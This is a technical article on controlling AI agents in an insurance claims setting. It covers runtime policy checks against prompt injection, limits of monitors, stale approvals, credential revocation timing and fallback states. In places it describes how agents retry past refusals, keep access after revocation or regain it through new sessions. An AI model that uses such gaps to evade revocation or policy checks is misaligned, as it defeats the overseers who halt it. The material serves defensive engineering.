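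If ten rules each give a probability of 0.1, then v = 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.65. The paper acknowledges that ten low probabilities could therefore block an action that no single rule would stop. The formula also treats the rules as independent, so if two rules react to the same feature of an email, that feature is counted twice. In Kyvvu's product, the scores only indicate severity, because nobody has yet compared them with actual violation rates. Yes-or-no rules avoid most of these problems, and the paper says that the large majority of rules organisations need are of that type.

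Even a simple rule can block legitimate actions. One of Errico's example rules blocks any email to an outside address once the session has involved personal data. Nearly every insurance claim contains personal data, so this rule would stop the assistant from emailing any customer after opening that customer's file. The insurer would need a narrower rule that checks whether the recipient is the policyholder on the claim. AARM also requires the software to treat unclassified data as highly sensitive, which is cautious but will cause more refusals until someone labels the data.

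AARM can optionally measure whether an agent is gradually drifting from its task. Software converts the user's request and the proposed action into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then calculates the distance between them as 1 minus their cosine similarity. A large distance can trigger a deferral or a review. Errico gives no threshold and no evidence of how well this works. An unusual but necessary step could be far from the wording of the request, while a duplicate payment would be very close to it.

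### What no runtime check can enforce

Even a check with a perfect history has a theoretical limit. The computer scientist Fred Schneider described it in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) for monitors that follow a program step by step and stop it when the next step would break a rule. Such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. A violation of such a rule occurs at a definite point, and nothing afterwards can repair it.

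"Never pay more than the invoiced amount" is a safety property, but "pay every valid claim eventually" is not, because the payment could always come later, so the monitor can never establish a violation. If the insurer adds a 30-day time limit, the monitor can detect the failure on day 31, but stopping the assistant won't pay the customer. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in Sapien, which can block an unauthorised call but can't make an agent resume work it has abandoned.

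A monitor also cannot check some secrecy rules, because they concern more than one possible run of the program. A letter reveals something about a medical report if a different report would have led to a different letter, but the monitor observes only the run that takes place. A practical check has to use a stricter rule instead, such as blocking outside emails after the agent has read the report, which is one reason rules against leaks also block harmless messages.

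Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied a more capable kind of monitor in *Edit Automata* (2005). Besides stopping a program, an edit automaton can suppress a single step and let the program continue, or insert a step of its own. In these terms, AARM denies a call by suppressing it, and modifies a call by suppressing it and inserting a different one. When a deferred call later goes ahead, the monitor has suppressed it and then inserted it again.

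With these powers, a monitor can enforce some rules that it could not enforce by only stopping the program. Suppose every payment must have a ledger entry, and the assistant normally pays before writing the entry. A monitor that can only stop the assistant cannot ensure that the entry follows once it has allowed the payment. An edit automaton can hold the payment until the assistant requests the entry, then release both. But this works only if the assistant can continue without the result of the payment. If the monitor holds a database look-up, the assistant cannot continue because it needs the result.

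### When an approval is out of date

A check can be correct when it runs and still permit the wrong action if the facts change before the action takes effect. In Bhadane and colleagues' example, a $4,800 approval was within the agent's $5,000 limit until a revised estimate raised the loss to $7,200. To prevent this, they separate the approval, a recorded decision by a person or an agent, from the allowance, the software's permission to act on that decision.

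The software ties the allowance to the state of the case. When it grants the allowance, it records every input to the decision, including the $4,800, the $5,000 limit, the agent's authority and the version of the rules. The revised estimate changes one of those inputs, so the allowance lapses. Just before payment, the connector checks whether the allowance is still current. Because it isn't, the software evaluates the case again and sends it to a senior reviewer. The old allowance stays invalid even if a later correction brings the estimate back to $4,800, since the log still contains the change.

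The paper acknowledges that a simpler system, which compared the amount with the limit just before payment, would also catch this case. Its other example shows more clearly what the allowance adds. An insurer is considering cover for a commercial property worth $8.2 million, which needs a senior underwriter's approval. The file contains three exceptions to the underwriting guidelines, and the senior underwriter reviews and approves them. Then an inspector reports a fourth. A system that checked only the amount and whether a senior underwriter had approved would still let the agent commit the insurer, because no amount has crossed a limit and the approval on file is genuine. The allowance lapses because the senior underwriter gave that approval when there were only three exceptions.

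In the 42-case replay, 23 actions should not have gone ahead given the final facts. The system that checks only once allowed 15 of them, and the new design allowed one. In that case, the facts changed after the action was sent but before it was complete, so the software could only compensate for it.

As a result, the number of actions sent to a person rose from 5 to 14 out of 43, or from about 12 to 33 per cent. The software also held one legitimate payment unnecessarily because its amount had changed, even though it remained within the same limit.

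The software can avoid missing a relevant change by cancelling the allowance whenever anything in the case changes. In five further cases, each with 10 to 20 irrelevant events, this caused 74 repeat checks and cancelled five valid allowances. Tracking only the listed inputs caused no repeat checks. But if the list omits a relevant input, the software will keep an outdated allowance in force when that input changes.

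Because Bhadane and colleagues wrote the cases themselves, these figures can't predict how much extra work a real claims department would face, and the paper reports no delays. The guarantee depends on new facts reaching the log. If the revised estimate is still in an adjuster's inbox, the payment will go ahead. The software also has to treat the final check and the payment as one uninterrupted step, so that nothing can change between them.

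Even a valid allowance doesn't ensure that a payment happens only once. If the payment service's confirmation gets lost, the connector may try again and pay twice. The usual precaution is an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same on every attempt so that the service can recognise a repeat. This works only if the service supports these keys.

### What recent engines blocked, and what they cost

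Researchers have tested several policy engines in 2026, mostly against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent reads, such as an email or web page. They often use AgentDojo, a test set that simulates office work, banking, travel and messaging. The tests don't cover every kind of unwanted behaviour, but a rule that blocks a payment works the same way whether the payment came from an attack or a mistake.

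Sapien uses a model to write a separate policy for each task before the agent starts. This model normally receives only the user's request and the tool descriptions, so text an attacker has planted elsewhere can't influence it. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the policy might let the agent read the list of invoices and then make one payment, to Acme, for an amount on that list. Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien on AgentDojo and on Toolathlon, which has longer tasks and over 600 tools.

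In *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a model proposes general rules before deployment, based on tool descriptions, ordinary tasks and past failures. A solver, a program that searches for logical counterexamples, then checks whether any combination of facts would make the rules permit something they should forbid. In the main tests, people also reviewed the rules. The researchers used AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a set of less predictable tasks in which the agent often has to follow legitimate instructions from third parties.

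| Engine and test set | Unwanted actions | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Sapien on AgentDojo | Rules exclude 93–95% of 949 attacks | 1 to 5 fewer out of 97 |
| Sapien on Toolathlon | Rules exclude 65% of 212 attacks | Within 4% of an unrestricted agent |
| ActGov on AgentDojo | Attack success falls from 3–7% to 0% | Falls from 65–88% to 61–76% |
| ActGov on AgentDyn | Attack success falls from 4–11% to 0.4–0.7% | Falls from 47–77% to 43–67% |

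The ranges cover four AI models, except in the Toolathlon row, which is for one.

The two sets of attack figures measure different things. Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent, and checked whether the rules allowed any sequence of calls that achieved the attacker's goal. Zhang and colleagues ran agents and counted the attacks that succeeded. Most of those attacks failed even without an engine, so ActGov had few left to prevent. Sapien's 65 per cent on Toolathlon may therefore be better protection than it appears. A simple list of permitted tools excluded only 32 per cent of the same attacks.

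In one lost task, a Sapien policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel", as in the user's request, but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". On Toolathlon, the agent got past 84 per cent of refusals within one further attempt. On AgentDojo, an allowed call followed only 17 of 54 refusals, mostly because the refused call was the only one that could complete the task.

ActGov's rules transferred poorly to unfamiliar work. An unrestricted agent using the model DeepSeek-v4-pro completed 76.7 per cent of ordinary AgentDyn tasks. The agent completed 60 per cent with rules developed for AgentDyn, but only 10 per cent with rules developed for AgentDojo. No attacks succeeded in that last test, but this is weak evidence of security because the agent did so little. An insurer that buys a ready-made set of rules should expect to adapt it to its own claims.

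Sapien's fixed checks took less than a millisecond per step, and intercepting and logging a call on Toolathlon took another 15 to 45 milliseconds. Writing the policy took an average of 148 seconds per Toolathlon task. The average task took 679 seconds with the engine and 548 without it. An insurer whose assistant does the same job every day can write its rules once, so the checks would delay most calls by only milliseconds. The main results for ActGov do not include timings.

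### Fixed rules and model-based judges

The decision point can apply fixed rules or ask another AI model to judge whether an action seems acceptable. Kaptein and colleagues argue for fixed rules because the same inputs always produce the same verdict, so an auditor can reproduce a decision months later. Fixed rules are also faster. In Tiffany and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, asking a judge model added 1.4 to 3.5 seconds per task.

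*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) compared a set of logical rules, a hand-written scoring program and a language model, giving each the same structured facts. All three classified all 20 test scenarios correctly. Results became much worse when the researchers removed the rules about combinations of actions and about whether a tool behaved as described. This suggests that the choice of rules mattered more than the kind of software applying them. But 20 scenarios are too few to reveal a modest difference, and the facts were already structured. One of the two authors works for the security company SentinelOne.

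Judges have an advantage when a verdict depends on the meaning of a text, because no fixed rule can tell, for example, whether a letter summarises a policy document faithfully. More than 80 per cent of the attacks that Sapien's rules failed to exclude depended on meaning in this way, usually because the harm lay in the content of a message or file. The analysis assumed that an attacker could fool every judge, so it doesn't show how many of these attacks a judge would have caught.

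Sapien combines fixed rules with a judge that answers one narrow question and sees only the texts it needs. The judge can refuse calls that the rules permit, but it can't override them to allow a forbidden call. An attacker who fools the judge with a planted sentence may get a misleading summary through, but can't change its recipient if the rules specify one.

In ActGov, a model labels certain facts, such as whether an account number came from the user or from an untrusted email, and fixed rules then produce the verdict. This is easier to audit than asking a model a general question about safety. But if the model wrongly labels the account number as coming from the user, the rules may permit the payment, and they will do so every time they receive that label. The solver can't detect this error because it checks the rules, not the accuracy of the labels.

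For the claims assistant, fixed rules should therefore govern the account, the amount and the invoice. A judge could check the wording of letters, but it should only be able to hold them for a member of staff to review.

### Changing a rule while agents are running

An organisation will sometimes need to change a rule while its agents are running. Kaptein and colleagues recommend numbering each version of the rules and recording that number with every verdict. They also suggest first running a new rule in a flag-only mode, in which the software logs what the rule would have done but does not act on it. The insurer can then find out how many legitimate payments the rule would block.

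That trial period suits routine changes, but not when the assistant is already paying duplicates. It seems reasonable to let staff tighten a rule at once but require testing before anyone loosens one. Software can help tell the two apart. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier engine, Progent, that uses a solver to determine whether an update widens or narrows the set of calls an agent may make.

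A policy change also has to apply to actions that already have permission. Suppose the assistant gets permission at 11:50 a.m. for a €1,840 payment that is due to go out in the 6 p.m. batch, and at noon the insurer lowers the limit to €1,000. In Bhadane and colleagues' design, the new policy version invalidates the earlier permission, and the check before dispatch sends the payment to a person. If the software checked only at 11:50, the payment would go out under the old limit.

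New rules take time to reach every decision point. Open Policy Agent, an open-source engine that Errico names as a possible component of AARM, can download its rules in bundles from a central server. By default, it waits 60 to 120 seconds between downloads, according to its documentation. In two minutes, a dozen instances of the assistant, each making a call every ten seconds, could make 144 payments of €1,840 each under the old rule, a total of €264,960.

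Caching can extend the delay. To save time, an enforcement point may store a verdict and reuse it for identical calls. If it keeps verdicts for five minutes, the old rule could remain in effect for seven. For payments, a stored verdict is dangerous even when no rule has changed, because a duplicate payment is an identical call. The enforcement point would reuse the first "allow" even though the invoice had since been paid.

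For emergencies, the insurer could have the decision point read a single shared setting, "payments suspended", before every payment. A change to the setting would then apply to the next call without waiting for a download. This adds a look-up to each payment, and because the check must fail closed, payments would also stop whenever the setting was unavailable. The setting would not stop payments that have already passed their last check, or any program that uses the assistant's credential to reach the payment service directly.

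## Issuing credentials that can be withdrawn quickly

A program that bypasses the policy check still needs a credential that the payment service accepts, so revoking the credential also stops the program, provided the revocation takes effect quickly. The 38-minute halt in the earlier example included one minute for the stop order to arrive everywhere. If revocation is the only control that works and the assistant's token stays valid for an hour after the order, that minute becomes an hour and the halt takes 97 minutes.

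Most of that hour results from decisions the insurer makes before the assistant starts work, such as whose identity it uses and how long each credential lasts.

### An identity of its own

In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), provisioning begins before anyone issues a credential. The organisation names an owner for the agent and records its purpose, operating environment and permitted tools. It then registers the agent under a unique identifier, along with details such as who may use it and whether it may create sub-agents.

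The agent should have its own identity, separate from that of the person who launches it. Suppose a claims handler called Maria starts the agent under her own login. It can then open everything she can, including files unrelated to claims, and the log shows her name on every payment it makes. If the agent starts making duplicate payments and staff disable the login to stop it, they also lock Maria out while she is trying to find the duplicates.

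Agents shouldn't share an identity with each other either. If the claims assistant and a marketing agent use the same key, staff can't stop one without stopping the other. Ev Kontsevoy, who runs the identity-software company Teleport and sells a remedy for this problem, argues in TechInformed that most companies can track people and system logins but not which agent started an action. The dozen instances of the claims assistant also need their own identifiers, grouped under one name, so that staff can cut off a single faulty instance or all twelve.

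SPIFFE is a set of open specifications for giving each workload (a running program) an identifier and a document that proves it. SPIRE is the usual software for issuing these documents. According to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts*, a SPIRE helper program on each machine checks the identity of any workload that requests a document. Identra's *What is SPIFFE?* explains that a stolen API key (a fixed secret string) works from anywhere, whereas SPIRE issues a document only to a process with the registered characteristics, such as the right host machine or program file. These checks identify the program but don't assess its behaviour, so a claims assistant that pays every invoice twice would still pass them.

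Standards written specifically for agents are still drafts. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) recommends applying existing standards to agents instead of inventing new ones. Its six authors work for companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, has since adopted the proposal and replaced it with its own draft. SecureW2's *The IETF Just Told AI Agents to Get Certificates*, a vendor's summary of the March 2026 version, reports that this version required exactly one identifier per agent and called static API keys "an antipattern for agent identity".

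### Narrow permissions, short lifetimes and a broker

The assistant next needs permission for its current task. OAuth, a widely used framework for giving programs limited access to a service, provides this through a procedure called token exchange. The assistant presents its own token and one that represents Maria, and the issuer returns a new token for a particular service. The new token can name Maria as the person the work is for and the assistant as the program doing it. For the burst pipe, it might permit only payments on claim W-20714.

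Token exchange doesn't ensure that permissions get narrower. IETF's *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), an individual proposal rather than an agreed standard, points out that the exchanged token records the delegation chain only for information. The issuer therefore needs its own rule that a new token never permits more than the token it came from.

An identity can last for years while each credential lasts minutes. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* calls this the strongest pattern, though it says other designs may suit some deployments. According to Identra, SPIRE by default issues certificates that last an hour and signed text tokens that last five minutes.

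An AI agent shouldn't hold the keys to other services. A separate program called a credential broker can store them instead. To make a payment, the agent proves its identity to the broker and sends it the request. The broker then adds the payment service's key and forwards the request. Because the agent never receives the key, it can't copy it into an email. Staff can also cut off the agent's access at the broker within seconds, even if the payment service's key lasts a year. The connector in Bhadane and colleagues' design works in a similar way.

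Payments stop if the broker fails, and an intruder who controls it can use every key it holds. The broker also provides no protection if a developer has left a second copy of the key in the assistant's configuration file. According to the IETF proposal, no standard yet defines how an agent can use a credential without seeing it, so an insurer has to build or buy its own arrangement.

*Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a component outside the agent that keeps private keys in secure hardware. A service grants a short-lived token only after checking, among other things, that the credential is still valid and that the agent's mandate permits the action. When the organisation's login system reports a revocation, the authenticator destroys the corresponding keys. This should also disable tokens already issued, because they are useless without the agent's key.

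### Four ways to end access

The residual access time of a credential already in use depends on how a revocation reaches the receiving system. In the formulas below, R is the worst-case residual access time, measured from when the issuer acts on the order.

**Waiting for expiry.** The issuer refuses to renew the token and everyone waits for it to run out. If tokens last for a time T and the receiving system's clock is slow by ε, then

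R = T + ε

The worst case is a token issued just before the order. If tokens last one hour and the assistant makes one call every ten seconds, it could make another 360 duplicate payments of €1,840, a total of €662,400. Access tokens in Entra, Microsoft's identity service, last one hour by default, according to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation*. Microsoft also warns that Azure DevOps, its service for software teams, can take up to an hour to respond when a user's account is deleted if it waits for the token to expire.

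**Asking the issuer.** With introspection, the receiving system asks the issuer whether a token is still active. Richer (2015), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection*, lets the receiving system store the answer to reduce traffic. If it stores answers for a time C, then

R = C, or the time left on the token if that is shorter

Suppose the payment service checks a token at 2:00:00, gets the answer "active" and stores it for 30 seconds. If staff revoke the token at 2:00:01, payments still go through until 2:00:30. Richer notes that highly sensitive systems can stop storing these answers. A revocation then applies to the next request, but the issuer has to answer a query for every call.

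**Pushed events.** The issuer can instead send a message to the receiving systems as soon as something changes. Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025), in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, standardise these messages, including one for a revoked session and one for a changed credential. The standard covers both "human or robotic users". If delivery takes a time D, then

R = D if the message arrives, and T + ε if it doesn't

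A session message can include the time of the revocation, so an organisation that logs when each message arrives can measure D instead of relying on a vendor's estimate.

**Proof of life.** In the methods above, someone has to refuse a renewal, answer a query or deliver a message. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, proposes credentials that stop working when a regular signal stops. A parent agent, which launches and directs sub-agents, signs a short message called a heartbeat every h seconds. To make a call, a sub-agent signs the request with its own key and attaches a recent heartbeat. The receiving system verifies both signatures and rejects any heartbeat older than a maximum age W. For this it needs only its clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key. Once an operator stops the parent,

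R = W + h + ε

Deochake recommends a heartbeat every 10 seconds and a maximum age of 30 seconds. The software counts age in whole intervals, so it accepts a heartbeat during the interval in which the parent signed it and the next three. A heartbeat from 2:00:00 therefore works until 2:00:40. If the operator stops the parent just after 2:00:00, its sub-agents keep access for 40 seconds, compared with 31 seconds if the operator stops it at 2:00:09.

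The next table applies the formulas to one instance of the assistant that makes a call every ten seconds. It ignores clock error.

| Method | Example | Worst-case residual access time | Calls in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | One-hour token | 60 min | 360 |
| Expiry | Five-minute token | 5 min | 30 |
| Introspection | Answers stored for 30 seconds | 30 s | 3 |
| Pushed event | Entra's stated maximum delay | 15 min | 90 |
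| Pushed event | No message arrives; 28-hour Entra token | 28 h | 10,080 |
| Proof of life | Deochake's recommended settings | 40 s | 4 |

### How well the heartbeats worked

Deochake's measurements mostly agree with the formula. With the recommended settings, the longest measured residual access time was 39.2 seconds. In one shorter test, a sub-agent two levels below the stopped agent kept its access for 8.16 seconds, slightly over the stated 8-second limit, although the paper counts this as a pass.

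Another test used five AI workers continuously calling tools. After the researcher stopped their parent, workers with ordinary one-hour tokens made 175 more calls in the roughly 45 seconds before the measurement ended. Workers with heartbeats made 48 more calls in about 12 seconds and none after that. This is a large improvement, but any of those 48 calls could have been irreversible.

The paper claims a 90-fold reduction in residual access time, from 3,600 seconds with one-hour tokens to 40 seconds with heartbeats. Compared with five-minute tokens, the reduction is 7.5-fold, and a 30-second token expires sooner than the heartbeat does. The main advantage of heartbeats is that the receiving system doesn't have to contact the issuer.

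The guarantee also fails if an intruder steals the parent's signing key, because the intruder can keep producing heartbeats until someone tells every receiving system to reject that key. A clock that is 30 seconds slow extends the worst-case access time from 40 seconds to 70. The heartbeats also start again if the insurer's software automatically restarts a stopped parent with the same key.

Each receiving system must also support the check. Deochake suggests giving the underlying token a long lifetime, such as 24 hours, because the heartbeat limits its use. A service that ignores heartbeats would accept that token until it expires. Deochake, who works for SentinelOne, ran the benchmarks on a single workstation and simulated the wide-area networks, so the tests don't show how the system would perform across real data centres. *Condition-Bounded Credentials for Workload and Agent Identity*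 (Nguyen-Huu, Nikitin and O'Leary, 2026) proposes a related scheme in which a credential is valid only while the workload can be shown to be present.

### The cost of short lifetimes

Shorter lifetimes mean more renewals. If N agents each renew a token when it expires, the issuer handles N / T renewals a second. For 10,000 agents:

- with five-minute tokens, 10,000 / 300 ≈ 33 renewals a second
- with 30-second tokens, 10,000 / 30 ≈ 333 renewals a second

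In practice, software renews earlier to leave time for a retry. According to ypeavler's *Workload Identity in a Hurry* (2026), SPIRE renews certificates halfway through their lifetime. Doing the same with these tokens would double the load to about 67 and 667 renewals a second. It would not shorten the worst-case residual access time, because the issuer might still have created a token just before the order.

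Introspection creates a similar load. With 10,000 agents each making a call every ten seconds, the issuer answers 1,000 queries a second if the receiving systems don't store its answers, and about 333 if they keep each one for 30 seconds. With heartbeats, the parent signs one message per interval, regardless of how many sub-agents it has. Sending a message of about 168 bytes to 10,000 sub-agents every ten seconds takes about 168 kilobytes a second.

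A well-built issuer can probably handle a few hundred renewals a second. Availability is a harder problem, because every agent with a 30-second token needs to reach the issuer every half-minute. Microsoft tried shorter token lifetimes and found that they made its services less reliable without eliminating the risks. It chose pushed events instead, and extended the lifetime of tokens that support them to as much as 28 hours. *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) cautions that longer lifetimes aren't necessarily good.

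If each of the insurer's dozen instances makes one payment request every ten seconds, checking every payment with the issuer takes only 1.2 queries a second, so there's little reason to store the issuer's answers. Five-minute tokens should be enough for looking up policy documents, unless the documents contain medical data, which the assistant could disclose before the token expires.

### When the issuer is down

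With expiring tokens, agents keep working during an issuer outage until their tokens run out. The outage can't prolong a revoked agent's access because the issuer isn't renewing tokens, but healthy agents also stop when theirs expire. If agents renew five-minute tokens halfway through, they can keep working through an outage of up to two and a half minutes, while 30-second tokens allow only 15 seconds. After a longer outage, all 10,000 agents may request new tokens at once.

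Some organisations accept longer access so that workloads can keep running through an outage. SPIRE has an optional setting for how long an outage workloads should survive, and SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference* gives its minimum as 24 hours. A certificate that can outlast a 24-hour outage also remains valid for over 24 hours after a revocation, unless something else blocks it.

With introspection, if the receiving system can't get a new answer once the stored one runs out, it either fails closed, which stops payments, or fails open, which lets a revoked token work until it expires. Deochake treats failing open as a property of introspection, but whether a system fails open depends on how developers program it.

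When revocations are pushed as events, work can continue normally during an outage, but new revocations can't be sent, so a token with 20 hours left may keep working for 20 hours. An organisation that uses long-lived tokens therefore needs a way to block an agent at the receiving system.

Once the receiving systems have the parent's public key, heartbeats no longer depend on the issuer. But healthy sub-agents lose access if the parent's heartbeats don't get through for 40 seconds. In Deochake's simulation, losing 10 per cent of heartbeats in the network caused 0.15 per cent of legitimate requests to fail. Operators can allow a grace period, but three extra ten-second intervals would raise the longest time a sub-agent could keep access after revocation from 40 seconds to 70.

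### What Microsoft, AWS and Okta document

Microsoft aims for Entra's revocation events to take effect almost immediately but says delays of up to 15 minutes are possible. That figure applies only to certain events: deleting or disabling a user, changing or resetting a password, turning on multifactor authentication, revoking a user's refresh tokens (the credentials that programs use to obtain new access tokens) or detecting high user risk. Changes to access policies and group membership can take up to a day, so an agent removed from a group called "may approve payments" could keep that permission until the next day.

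Those events all concern users, so an insurer should test whether they also work for an agent with its own identity. In *Some ramblings around Continuous access evaluation, support for Graph and service principals*, michev tested a service principal (Microsoft's term for a program's identity) and observed behaviour that the documentation appeared to rule out.

*Permissions for temporary security credentials*, from Amazon's cloud platform, AWS, explains that nobody can revoke a temporary credential once it is issued, but that AWS evaluates the credential's permissions on each request. An administrator can therefore remove those permissions while the credential remains valid. Otherwise, the credential could remain useful until it expires, and *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* gives lifetimes of 15 minutes to 36 hours.

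To remove the permissions, the administrator revokes the active sessions of a role, which is a set of permissions that people and programs can take on for a session. According to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*, this adds a rule that denies every action to sessions issued before a cut-off time. The cut-off is about 30 seconds after the administrator acts, which gives the rule time to spread through AWS's systems. If the administrator acts at 2:35:00, the rule blocks sessions issued up to about 2:35:30. A session issued at 2:36 works normally, so the assistant can regain access by starting a new session unless the administrator has also removed its right to take on the role.

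The rule applies to everything that uses the role, so if the claims assistant shares a role with the program that sends renewal notices, both stop. AWS also documents a way to block the sessions of a specific user, but an emergency is simpler to handle if each agent has its own role. The cut-off rule doesn't affect requests signed with long-term keys, so staff have to disable those keys separately.

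Okta, which sells identity software, offers a kill switch for AI agents. As of June 2026, Okta described it as a manual procedure in which an administrator disables the agent's record, the linked application and the associated authorisation server. The agent then can't obtain new tokens, but its existing tokens work until they expire unless the administrator revokes them too. Suspicious behaviour doesn't trigger the switch, though Okta says it plans to add automatic triggers. It advises customers who need a fast response to set up monitoring alerts and keep a written procedure. An insurer using this switch couldn't achieve the eight-minute halt described earlier, which relied on an automatic stop.

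### Credentials that agents pass on

Suppose the claims assistant delegates a fraud check at 2:30 p.m., and the fraud-check agent receives its own one-hour token. Revoking the assistant's token at 2:35 leaves the fraud-check agent with access until 3:30. If that agent can renew its own token, its access may continue indefinitely.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe other ways authority can outlast the original token. A token may authorise a queued job, or a reservation that another company later completes without checking the token again. Their proposed procedure first stops the issuer from granting anything new under the old authority. Each receiving system then sets up a "fence" that blocks actions relying on that authority. Finally, the software accounts for every remaining credential, job and message.

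Zhu and Wang tested a prototype on 17 scripted cases without real outside providers. When the software only cancelled the task, or only stopped the issuer from granting new authority, an action scheduled earlier still went through. When it also installed the fences, the receiving system rejected the action. All 17 cases had the expected result, but Zhu and Wang designed the cases themselves, so the tests show that the mechanism can work but not how often it would work in a real company. Both authors list Accentrust, a company, as an affiliation.

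A simple way to handle sub-agents is to store agents as a family tree and revoke a whole branch at once. *xChk* (2026) describes software that revokes all of an agent's descendants and their API keys when someone deletes the agent. Heartbeats have a similar effect. In Deochake's largest test with AI agents, stopping the agent at the top of a four-level hierarchy ended access for the other 48 within 16 seconds.

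A family tree is too simple a model when a sub-agent works for two parents. If the fraud-check agent serves both the claims assistant and an underwriting assistant, revoking the whole branch under the claims assistant would also stop fraud checks for underwriting. *VERA* (2026) therefore proposes revoking the link between two agents and keeping any agent that still has another valid source of authority.

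*VERA* requires software that revokes several links at once to calculate their combined effect. If the insurer withdraws both assistants' authority over the fraud-check agent, software that processes each withdrawal separately may leave the agent running, because each time the other link still appears valid. When the software processes the two withdrawals together, the result is that the agent must stop.

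Even when the fraud-check agent keeps running for underwriting, it shouldn't use underwriting's authority to finish the claims assistant's jobs. Zhu and Wang allow a job to continue only if the software explicitly reassigns it to a source of authority that is sufficient by itself and doesn't depend on the revoked one.

Staff may also distrust an agent before they're ready to revoke anything. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) covers the case where a sub-agent's credential is still valid but the agent above it has become suspect. The software then restricts only the operations that depend on the suspect agent. For example, the fraud-check agent could continue to read invoices while its results for the claims assistant are held for a member of staff.

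### Keys held by other companies

An organisation may also give credentials to outside companies. Suppose the insurer lets a document-analysis firm read its email archive through an API key. If the firm reports a break-in and deletes its copy of the key, the intruder's copy still works. Only the system that issued the key can cancel it, so the insurer's register should record which system issued each outside company's key and which staff can cancel it.

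NHIMG's *What should teams do when AI agent access needs to be cut* warns that revocation becomes fragmented when an agent works across several online services that each manage their own tokens. A single kill switch can't reach them all. Some platforms help with part of this. AWS customers, for instance, can end an outside provider's temporary access before it expires, according to AWS's *Revoke Temporary delegation access*.

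*The Revocation Horizon*, an unsigned commentary from Verik Editorial, describes a 2026 break-in at Vercel, a web-hosting company, that used tokens stolen from another firm. In February, malicious software on a computer at Context.ai, which offered an AI office tool, stole tokens that the firm held for its users. One user was a Vercel employee who had granted the tool every permission it requested. In April, Vercel disclosed that an intruder had used the stolen tokens to enter its Google Workspace, and there had gained access to internal settings and some customers' credentials.

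Verik Editorial calls the two months a revocation gap but doesn't mention anyone ordering the tokens revoked during that time. Faster revocation wouldn't have helped until someone discovered the theft. Narrower permissions would have limited the harm from the first day, and short token lifetimes could have ended the access even if no one noticed the theft, provided the thief couldn't renew them.

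### Revoking in an order that prevents renewal

The order of these steps matters because many programs automatically request a new token when a service rejects the old one. Microsoft's documentation describes this behaviour for programs that support its revocation events. Suppose staff revoke the claims assistant's token at 2:35:00 but disable renewal only at 2:36:00. The payment service rejects the next call, the assistant's software requests a new one-hour token, and the issuer grants it at 2:35:10. The assistant then has access until 3:35:10, even though staff have completed both steps.

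A safer order, based largely on Zhu and Wang's protocol, is:

1. **Stop all renewal.** Suspend the agent's identity at every issuer, along with its refresh tokens, long-term keys and right to take on roles. Do the same for sub-agents whose authority comes only from this agent. Prevent the software that replaces failed instances from registering new ones.
2. **Block existing credentials.** Close the agent's access at the broker, revoke its tokens explicitly and have the receiving systems refuse its sessions. Start with systems that can take irreversible actions.
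3. **Cancel credentials held elsewhere.** Revoke tokens that the agent obtained for other services, and cancel outside companies' keys at the issuer. Pause queued jobs that no longer need a token.
4. **Confirm that access has ended.** Try to renew a credential and use an old one at each receiving system, with a harmless request such as a look-up.

If a receiving system can block the agent's identity instead of a particular token, staff should use that block immediately, even before disabling renewal. The system will then refuse both existing tokens and any new ones issued under that identity. Staff should still disable renewal, because another system may not have such a block.

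Staff should suspend the agent's record rather than delete it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* distinguishes registered, active, suspended and retired agents partly so that revocation doesn't erase the audit trail. During a halt, staff can also use the record to look up the agent's sub-agents and outside keys. NHIMG warns that stored tokens and queued actions can remain after an agent's record is deleted, so a missing entry in a dashboard doesn't prove that access has ended.

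Zhu and Wang's software reports that the old authority can no longer cause new actions, that it still can, or that there isn't enough evidence to tell. It never counts a timeout as success. If an outside company doesn't reply to the insurer's request to cancel a key, staff should treat the key as usable until the issuer confirms the cancellation or the key expires.

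## Choosing the state the system should fall back to

Revoking the claims assistant's credentials ends its access but leaves some claims half processed and customers waiting. The insurer has to decide beforehand how much of the work should continue and who will do the rest. Safety engineers call this choosing a safe state.

IEC 61508 defines a safe state as one in which equipment is free from unacceptable risk. For road vehicles, ISO 26262 similarly defines it as an operating mode, after a failure, without an unreasonable level of risk. Neither definition requires switching anything off. IEC 61508 also allows for intermediate safe states before a final one, and for safe states that last only while the equipment is continuously controlled.

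Like the train and the aircraft described earlier, agents differ in whether they are safe when switched off. An agent that drafts a newsletter can stop mid-sentence without harm. If an agent calls an engineer whenever a hospital's vaccine fridge gets too warm, stopping it overnight could let the vaccines spoil.

A safe state may also be safe only for a while. The insurer can stop assessing claims for an hour without much harm, but after a week some families will still have no working kitchen. Each fallback state therefore needs a time limit and a plan for what happens when that limit is reached.

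The equivalent in automated driving is the "minimal risk condition", a term from SAE J3016, which classifies levels of driving automation. It means a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) notes that, despite the name, the risk need not be objectively minimal, and that safety is outside J3016's stated scope. For example, a car parked on a railway crossing is stable and stopped but could still be hit by a train.

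### Six fallback states, from mild to severe

The table shows what each state would mean for the claims assistant.

| Fallback state | What continues | What may be left half done | Who must be able to take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse new tasks | Claims already started, including their payments | Nothing, unless a running task fails | Staff who receive new claims |
| Read-only | Look-ups, summaries and drafts | Claims that need a payment, a message or a change to a record | Staff who can enter the results themselves |
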